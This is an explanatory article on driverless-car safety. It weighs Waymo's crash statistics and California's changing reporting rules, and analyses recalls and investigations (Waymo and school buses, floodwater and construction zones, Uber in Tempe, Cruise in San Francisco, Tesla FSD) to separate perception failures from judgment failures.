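Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show much about how often it has them. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 over the 50 million miles in the study, and it had none. But human drivers would also get through 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

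The same rate gives a rough estimate of the miles needed for a comparison. If fatal crashes happen independently, the chance of having none in M million miles at the human rate is e^(−M/45), which falls to 5% at about 136 million miles. No fatal crashes over that distance would be reasonably good evidence that a fleet's rate is lower. Equally strong evidence would require about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and about 286 million with two.

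The number of miles needed to show a difference from human drivers depends on how safe the fleet really is. If its true rate were a fifth of the human rate, about 290 million miles would probably be enough. If it were half the human rate, about 900 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing the difference. These distances would change with a different benchmark, and the city streets where Waymo drives may be more or less deadly than the regional average.

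Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes since the IIHS study period ended. In San Francisco, a speeding vehicle ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in one of the other cars died. Shaban reported that this was the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and later died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

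Two of these three deaths came before the end of June 2026. By then Waymo had driven 271 million miles, over which the human rate would have led to about six fatal crashes. Human drivers would do that well or better about 6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, and one more death in that period, if these reports missed it, would raise the 6% to 15%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

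Waymo also offers evidence from simulation. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation doesn't require waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but its results are only as reliable as the reconstruction of what everyone else on the road would have done.

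### What a low crash rate does not explain

The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have caused or suffered less harm than human drivers would have on similar streets, but much weaker evidence about why. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that on a limited scale the cars were safer than people, and noted that people drive while impaired, tired or distracted. This may well explain part of the difference, but the study did not test it.

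Waymo's cars have rarely hit the car ahead. A human driver can cause such a crash by looking at a phone, which IIHS classed in 2020 as a perception error, or by following too closely, which it classed as a planning error. Waymo's cars might avoid these crashes because they always detect the brake lights, because they leave more room, or both. The number of crashes would be the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

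The same point follows from the formula for H. The less attentive person in the earlier table responded wrongly to 1.099% of hazards, and a machine with a 68% lower rate would have an H of about 0.35%. One such machine could have an m of 0.01% and a j of 0.34%, so its detection would be a hundred times better than the person's and its judgment more than three times worse. Another could have an m of 0.25% and the same judgment as the person. These numbers are again illustrative, but nobody could tell the two machines apart by counting crashes. The difference could still matter if the fleet moved to a city with more unusual hazards.

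Waymo's decision to make its cars follow the speed limit also contributes to their low crash rate, and this is a design choice rather than a result of better perception. The cars can also request information or advice from a person elsewhere, which Waymo says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Some of the judgment behind the low crash rate may therefore come from people.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In the few cases where the Waymo may have contributed, the mistake was nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Those look more like errors of judgment than errors of perception. But the review relied mainly on Waymo's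 own accounts, which can leave out what the car failed to detect.

One of the 78 also shows how a bad choice can go uncounted in the crash rate. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not equipped for freeway driving onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes without such contact. That is fair, since police data on human drivers leave them out too. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded this crash anyway.

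Crash data omit traffic violations that do not lead to a crash. When a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus and no child is crossing, the crash count does not change. If, for illustration, one such pass in 10,000 injured a child, a hundred passes would cause 0.01 injuries on average. The crash rate would reveal the problem only after many thousands of violations and some injured children. Specialists disagree about how much such errors matter when overall outcomes are good, but they need a record of the errors to debate the question.

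### Disengagements as a record of errors

For more than a decade, California collected reports that seemed to fill this gap. Its rules required companies testing automated cars to report every disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off automated driving during a test, either because the technology had detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control (or, in a driverless car, required somebody to switch the system off). Companies had to say who started each disengagement and describe its cause in language a non-technical person could understand.

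Disengagement reports cover errors that did not end in a crash, and their descriptions sometimes name the part of the system at fault, which could help separate failures of perception from failures of judgment. But the test driver usually decides whether an error has occurred. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites an analysis of the reports up to 2020 in which test drivers had started 80% of the disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

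A disengagement of this kind records a driver's opinion about what the car was going to do next. Because the driver takes over before the car does it, nobody finds out whether the driver was right. The earliest reports, up to January 2017, show one accident for every 178 disengagements. Some of the other 177 may have prevented accidents, so the ratio doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

The number also depends on company policy. If two companies use identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other lets the car carry on unless a collision looks likely, the cautious company will report more disengagements, although its cars are no worse and its testing is safer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, describes them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in its announcement of the last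 full year of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reporting requirement never applied to cars in commercial deployment, so the reports don't cover most of the driving behind Waymo's crash record.

### 6,584 reports and 312 descriptions

Ward analysed all 6,584 disengagements that companies reported for 2023. Many companies used templates, so the reports contained only 312 different descriptions. Ward used software to sort these into eight groups by shared words, then labelled the groups by hand.

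In the largest group, with 3,566 reports, the car departed from the safe behaviour people expected. Ward attributed 1,926 of these disengagements, or 29% of all reports, to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Taken at face value, that share would suggest that failures of judgment are very common in test driving.

The templates make this hard to accept as a measurement. If a company with a large test fleet uses the same sentence about wrong predictions whenever a driver takes over near another car, it can file hundreds of reports containing that sentence. Another company might describe identical events as perception problems, or just say that the driver felt uncomfortable. The total then depends on which company drove the most and which phrase it preferred. Grouping reports by vocabulary makes this worse, because reports from the same company use similar wording even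 when the events differ.

A template also gives very little information about the event. A car can predict a cyclist's path wrongly because it has misjudged the cyclist's intentions, or because it has placed the cyclist half a metre too far to the left. The description "incorrect prediction" fits both cases, although the second began as a perception error. According to Ward, researchers who tried to rebuild test scenarios from the reports up to 2022 found that many did not contain enough information to reconstruct what had happened.

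Ward also concludes that unsatisfactory plans were significantly more likely after a wrong prediction. The reports cannot establish this, because they include only drives that somebody interrupted. Cars presumably make many harmless wrong predictions, which would not appear in the reports. The 1,926 reports do support the more modest claim that companies often named prediction and planning as the problem when they had to explain why automated driving had stopped.

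### What California collects now

California dropped disengagement reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. The department agreed with companies that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that do not indicate a failure. The industry had an obvious interest in reporting less, but the 80% figure suggests that its argument had merit.

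The replacement is a set of narrower reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents them as new safety metrics, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which of them apply at each stage:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
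| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System failures | Yes | No | Only if a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | No | Yes | Yes, for cars that need no such person |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police notices of violations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At least in California, mileage reporting provides some of the data that Teoh and colleagues would have needed to calculate rates for other companies. Reports of immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops and cannot continue, should capture some of the stopping errors that rarely appear in crash rates.

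The change is less clearly an improvement as evidence about judgment. A system failure means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably, and a company reports one only if the test driver took over because of it. Suppose every component works as designed, but the car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist it has correctly detected. The old rule would have required a report if the driver took control for safety, whereas a company could now argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old reports were a poor record of such choices, but the new category may leave many of them out.

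Hard-braking reports may recover some of this information. They apply when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The company must report what kind of object caused the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it. A car closing at 15 metres per second on a pedestrian 30 metres away would reach them in two seconds at that speed. If that pattern recurs in good visibility, engineers can investigate whether the car is detecting people late or waiting too long to respond. Hard braking can also be the right response, so the number of events means little by itself. After complaints about the work involved, the California DMV dropped an earlier plan to make companies describe the contributing factors.

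Of these reports, only police notices are aimed directly at bad choices that harm nobody. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the state DMV within 72 hours. The number of notices will depend on how often officers see violations.

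## Driverless cars that detected a hazard and chose wrongly

Police notices and crash counts show that a car did something wrong, but rarely why. A few incidents are better documented because a recall or an accident investigation required the company to explain what its software detected and how it responded.

### How to read an incident report

Five questions bring out most of what such a record contains.

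1. What did the system register, and did it label the object correctly?
2. When did it register it? A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 0.8 seconds' warning to stop from 25 mph and 2.2 seconds' from 70 mph, plus whatever time it takes to react.
3. What did it predict that other road users would do?
4. What did it prioritise?
5. What could it still have done when it made the wrong choice?

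A stage failed in a way that mattered if correcting its output, while leaving the later stages as they were, would have prevented the harm or violation. Several stages can meet this test in the same incident. Blaming only the earliest error would classify almost every incident as a perception failure, since a better sensor could nearly always have detected something sooner.

The remedy is useful evidence too, because engineers usually change the part they believe was at fault. It is not conclusive, because a company may choose the quickest change available. The "Description of the cause" box is empty in the three Waymo recall reports below, so readers must infer the cause from the defect description, the chronology and the remedy. Waymo wrote all three reports and has an interest in how readers interpret them.

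### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, swung left across the front of it and drove down its other side. It passed close to children who were getting off.

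A car that steers around the corner of a school bus has detected the bus, but the manoeuvre does not show whether it also detected the lights and the stop arm. Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. From then on, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

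Waymo describes the cars as already "stopped or stopping" for the bus, so they had detected it and recognized in time that they needed to stop. They wrongly predicted that they were in somebody's way, and they prioritized clearing the way over waiting. A car that had already stopped could have stayed where it was.

Correcting either the prediction or the ranking would have prevented the violation. Correcting the ranking is better, because a car that always waits until the stop arm folds does not have to predict the bus driver's intentions. Waymo corrected the ranking, so its updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals.

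The failure also appeared without any reported change in the sensors. The features for avoiding priority vehicles predated the August release and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour before. In the earlier terms, j rose for one type of hazard while m presumably stayed the same, so testing the sensors before and after the update would have shown no difference. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that, if the behaviour was new, the safe miles driven on earlier software did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

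### What working sensors support

Waymo concedes in the recall report that driving past a stopped school bus may be riskier than staying put. It adds that no collisions occurred and that the sensor suite "remained fully functional" as the cars went by. Waymo is offering the cars' good perception as a reason to worry less about their bad choice to pass the bus.

Detecting a school bus may still make a Waymo's illegal pass less dangerous than a distracted driver's. A person who drives past the bus may not have noticed it, and somebody that inattentive could easily miss a child as well. A Waymo that has detected the bus is still monitoring the road and can brake for a child in view.

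But drivers have to stop for school buses partly because children can step out from where nobody can see them. A car that passes at 20 mph, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7.5 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind the bus 5 metres ahead, the car will hit the child. Stopping for the bus would prevent this, but perfect sensors would not, because the child was hidden until then.

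Waymo's statement also describes the sensors as designed to "detect and avoid" people, although avoiding them depends on the prediction and decision software, which had just misjudged a bus. The August release changed predictions about other road users in general, and Waymo does not say how it affected predictions about pedestrians. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

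The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring. School authorities documented 19 illegal passes in Austin and six in Atlanta. If each pass had an 11% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 25 passes. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but 25 passes are too few to rule it out. More harmless passes would rule out smaller risks too, and there were probably more than 25. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it judged other similar incidents highly likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

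### The fix and the recall query

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations connected with the defect, the last on 14 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a lawyer for the Austin school district complained that five violations had come after Waymo's 5 November letter offering reassurance about its updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet.

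The violations continued after every car had it. On 12 January 2026, a waiting car passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

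On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March.

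The fix may have helped even though most of the illegal passes came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened the query nearly 51 weeks after that. If the fleet had made two illegal passes a week during the nine weeks and one every two weeks afterwards, there would have been 18 passes before the fix and about 25 after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters. Changes in fleet size, school holidays and closer public attention would also affect the comparison.

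But a lower rate would not show that the fix was adequate. If the fix had removed the only cause, there should have been very few later incidents of any kind. The passes on 12 January and in the autumn look the same on video, but they appear to have different causes. In the autumn the cars ranked their priorities wrongly, whereas in January the car was unsure what it was looking at and received a wrong answer, which correcting the ranking would not have prevented. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can assign those incidents to a stage.

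The Austin school district proposed another remedy that did not depend on finding the cause. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would do so. Koopman reports that it refused. He also roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's view that its cars were better. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall report does not give the figures.

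### Floodwater

Waymo restricted its operations the same day that one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026. It used weather controls and map changes to avoid sending cars to places where a flooded, higher-speed road was likely, at times when the risk was high. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent fix and relying on these restrictions, rather than the cars' own judgment, to keep them out of floodwater.

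The car had time to slow down after detecting water that might be too deep. The recall report does not include any prediction the car made about what would happen if it drove in. It could have stopped without inconveniencing passengers, because nobody was on board.

This is good evidence of a wrong choice, though it doesn't quite prove that perception was adequate. A car cannot easily judge the depth of muddy water from its surface, and the word "potentially" in Waymo's description suggests that the software was uncertain. A decision threshold is meant to handle such uncertainty. If a needless stop did 1 unit of harm and driving into deep water did 20, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1/21, or about 5%. A better sensor would have resolved the uncertainty about depth, but a suitable threshold would have made the car stop even with the sensors it had.

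One detail in the report to NHTSA supports the same conclusion. Waymo confines the defect to "higher speed roadways", where its cars might slow down for such water without stopping. This suggests that on slower roads the cars stopped when they detected it. If so, they were responding differently to the same information. Hesitating to stop on a fast road is sensible because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, but the designers may have given that risk too much weight.

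### Construction zones

The construction-zone recall covers the 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The failure may therefore have been one of judgment, perception or both.

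In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these six cases were failures of identification. The company restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restrictions after introducing measures that included better recognition of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's "and/or" explanation applies to these seven, so some may have failed to recognise the zone while others recognised it and went in to avoid something else. Both could also have happened in the same car. For example, if the software gave the cones only a 30% chance of marking a closed lane, it might treat the closure as a minor concern and steer away from a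 hazard it was surer of. The low estimate would be a perception error, but whether 30% should have been enough to keep the car out is a question of priorities.

Engineers with the recordings could replay the drive in simulation and give the planner perfect information about the cones. If the simulated car still entered the coned-off area, its priorities were wrong. If it stayed out, better recognition would have kept the real car out, although a more cautious threshold might have done so too.

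Waymo's remedy addresses every stage that may have failed. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is useful under uncertainty because it reduces the harm whichever stage has failed. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected driverless cars had the new software four days later.

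### Tempe, 2018

Investigators had far more data about the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report gives the system's classifications and predictions almost second by second. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
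|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Made no prediction of her path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
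| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised the danger but held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow and sounded a warning |

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 44 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs only about 1.4 seconds' warning to stop. IIHS described the system as slow to identify her, which is a little generous, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

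The wrong labels did much of their harm by disrupting the software's predictions. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the road, although its detections showed her moving steadily across it. A system that kept using her earlier positions could have predicted the collision without identifying what she was. Even the right label might not have been enough, because Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

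Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised too many false alarms. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger or the test driver time to take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have slowed to about 17 mph by the point of impact, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly. It hit her at 39 mph. The delay probably made the crash much worse, but even without it the car would have hit her unless the system had predicted her path earlier.

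The test driver was looking at a phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of test drivers. The system's errors are separate from the driver's, because the car would have behaved the same way until the last fraction of a second whoever was sitting in it.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too. After stopping, it started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

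The driverless car made two separate decisions, and the serious error was in the second, after it had stopped. Its decision before the impact is hard to fault on the facts above, because it did brake and had very little time to react once the other driver's car threw the woman into its path.

Cruise explained that error in a recall of 950 vehicles the following month. The software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car. It was programmed to pull over after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic, and it responded that way here. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that one of the cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

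The failure therefore began when the car misclassified the collision and lost track of the person. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do in the situation it had wrongly identified. If it had correctly identified a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it would presumably have stayed where it was.

A more cautious rule would also have worked. A car that has hit something it cannot identify can wait for a person to look, and just before the impact the software had been tracking a pedestrian in front of the car, or had at least braked for something there. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a rule would leave more cars blocking the road after minor bumps, which pulling over was meant to avoid.

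Several of these cases involve a trade-off between caution and keeping traffic moving. Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's car moved to clear the lane, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses to avoid impeding them. Each preference is reasonable in ordinary traffic, where needless stops are common and can cause crashes. In these incidents, the software gave the preference too much weight or applied it in a situation its designers had not intended. A car that stopped whenever it was uncertain would avoid these errors but cause others, such as the crash described earlier behind a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway.

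### When the cameras may not have seen

The US investigation of Tesla's driving software concerns sensing itself. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires driver supervision, so the cars are not driverless. It relies on cameras alone because Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. At that point the company added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

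NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired the cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Better sensing could have helped directly in these cases, because a car cannot brake for a specific vehicle it has not detected, whatever priorities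 it is given.

Even so, sensing is only part of the suspected defect. A driver dazzled by the sun cannot see the car ahead, but knows that and can slow down. If FSD recognised that its view was poor, it could also slow down, or hand over to the driver in time. Recognising the poor view is a matter of detecting the state of its own cameras, while deciding what to do about it takes judgment. NHTSA suspects that the detection failed, or came too late for the driver to respond.

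According to NHTSA, Tesla stated in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Tesla also began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024. It analyzed the crashes and found that the update might have affected three of the nine, so it probably would not have affected the other six. The update may have improved since, and in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

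In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla, among other things, how long its system takes to recognise that its view is obstructed and how long it then takes to alert the driver. NHTSA also asked how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The answers could show whether the cameras had lost the vehicle ahead before the system could have known that anything was wrong. If the system had several seconds to notice the problem but failed to, the fault lies more with the warning software.

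NHTSA has not yet established that there is a defect. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis is normally the agency's last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall, and that the agency typically completes one within 18 months, which would be about September 2027.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the system had registered | Failing stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | A bus it needed to stop for | Predicting and choosing | Waymo's recall report |
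| Waymo, school buses after the fix | Varies or unknown | Not established | NHTSA query, still open |
| Waymo, floodwater, 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Choosing | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, Phoenix freeway closures, 2026 | Not the closure signs | Identifying | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, Bay Area construction, 2026 | Unclear | Identifying, choosing or both | Waymo's recall report |
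| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | An object, under changing labels | Identifying, predicting and choosing | NTSB investigation |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A collision, but the wrong kind | Identifying, then choosing | Cruise's recall and Exponent's analysis |
| Tesla, poor visibility | In some crashes, not the vehicle ahead | Sensing and handing over (suspected) | NHTSA investigation, still open |

The table leaves out the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately, and it raises the question of how fast the car should have been going.

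The number of rows can't show whether most failures of driverless cars are failures of judgment, because these incidents were found by looking for cars that detected a hazard and chose wrongly. Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. If five of seven randomly chosen incidents involved a wrong choice, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%.

The rows are also not comparable. The seven Bay Area cars all went wrong on one day and may have met the same cones. If they did, their errors are closer to one repeated failure than to seven independent ones. The school bus row covers dozens of events, and the flood row covers one that Waymo describes. Nobody has published how many school buses, flooded roads or construction zones the cars handled correctly, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for any of them.

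How an incident is discovered matters even more. Koopman notes that most known school bus cases come from Austin because buses there carry cameras that catch drivers who pass them illegally, whereas the Atlanta reports depend on somebody happening to see the car. Suppose cameras catch 90% of illegal passes in one city, and people notice only 10% of the times a car drives into water and comes out again. If each happened 20 times, the public record would include 18 illegal passes and only two cases of a car driving into water.

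Companies' own logs can also be biased, because engineers may find failures of judgment in them more easily than failures of perception. If a car detects water and drives in, the log contains the detection, and an engineer can search for similar cases. But the log may contain nothing to search for if the car fails to detect an object and happens not to hit it. Such errors tend to surface only after a crash or a complaint. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Cruise's first public account of the San Francisco crash left out the dragging.

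To estimate how often its cars miss hazards and how often they respond wrongly to those they detect, a company would have to randomly sample drives from its whole fleet, including uneventful ones. People would have to check the raw recordings for all hazards, including those the software missed, and record what the car did about each one. Even a large sample would contain few floods, so engineers would have to study the rarest hazards separately.

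## Reacting fast and slowing down early

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have. Even if it did, it may have been going too fast before she appeared.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account that draws on video from a school surveillance camera and the car itself. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, in clear weather and daylight, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, on the side away from the Waymo. She walked towards the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a stopped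 Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph. It was a school zone, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so the other two figures come only from Waymo.

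If they are right, the fast reaction probably spared the girl a much worse injury. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries about 5.4 times as much energy as one at 6 mph. Injury risk doesn't rise in exact proportion to energy, but the difference in energy is large.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo did not name the model behind the 14 mph figure. It was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a reference driver model that calculates what an attentive human driver would have done in the same situation.

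The model starts from a particular conflict, including how fast the car is going and how the other road user moves. It then needs two moments: when the first surprising evidence appears, and when the danger has become unmistakable. The gap between them is the ramp-up time. A child who bursts out from behind an SUV has a very short ramp-up time, while a car that drifts slowly out of its lane has a longer one. People respond sooner when the evidence builds quickly, so the model makes response time a straight-line function of ramp-up time. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers fitted the line to 36 real crashes and near-crashes involving attentive drivers:

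response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

After that delay, the simulated driver brakes or swerves. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the braking as increasing at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses the model as a pass mark for new software. Within each group of simulated conflicts, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. The standard is demanding in several ways. Waymo gives the model a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. It also simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose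 without knowing which would work best. A simulated collision with a child on foot counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury reaches 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

No real driver is this consistent, because everybody looks away from the road sometimes. On attention, then, the comparison is generous to people.

The NIEON comparison does not test the approach speed. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) separates staying out of a conflict from responding to one, and uses NIEON only for the response. An abstract of the same work on Waymo's website explains that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. If Waymo used the model this way for Santa Monica, the attentive human it modeled was also driving at 17 mph beside the queue when the girl appeared.

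This is a sensible way to isolate reactions. Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 16 conflicts from Waymo's Chandler reconstructions, each started by another road user. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%. Constant attention with human reactions would have achieved most of the benefit in these cases, and Waymo's faster response added a little more. These results don't show whether either driver should have approached the conflicts more slowly.

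### The speed before she appeared

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened an investigation five days after the collision into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children and other vulnerable people around. A crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

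Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. In September 2026 the NTSB page still carried the preliminary account from March and listed no probable cause. As of November, there was no sign that NHTSA had closed or upgraded its investigation.

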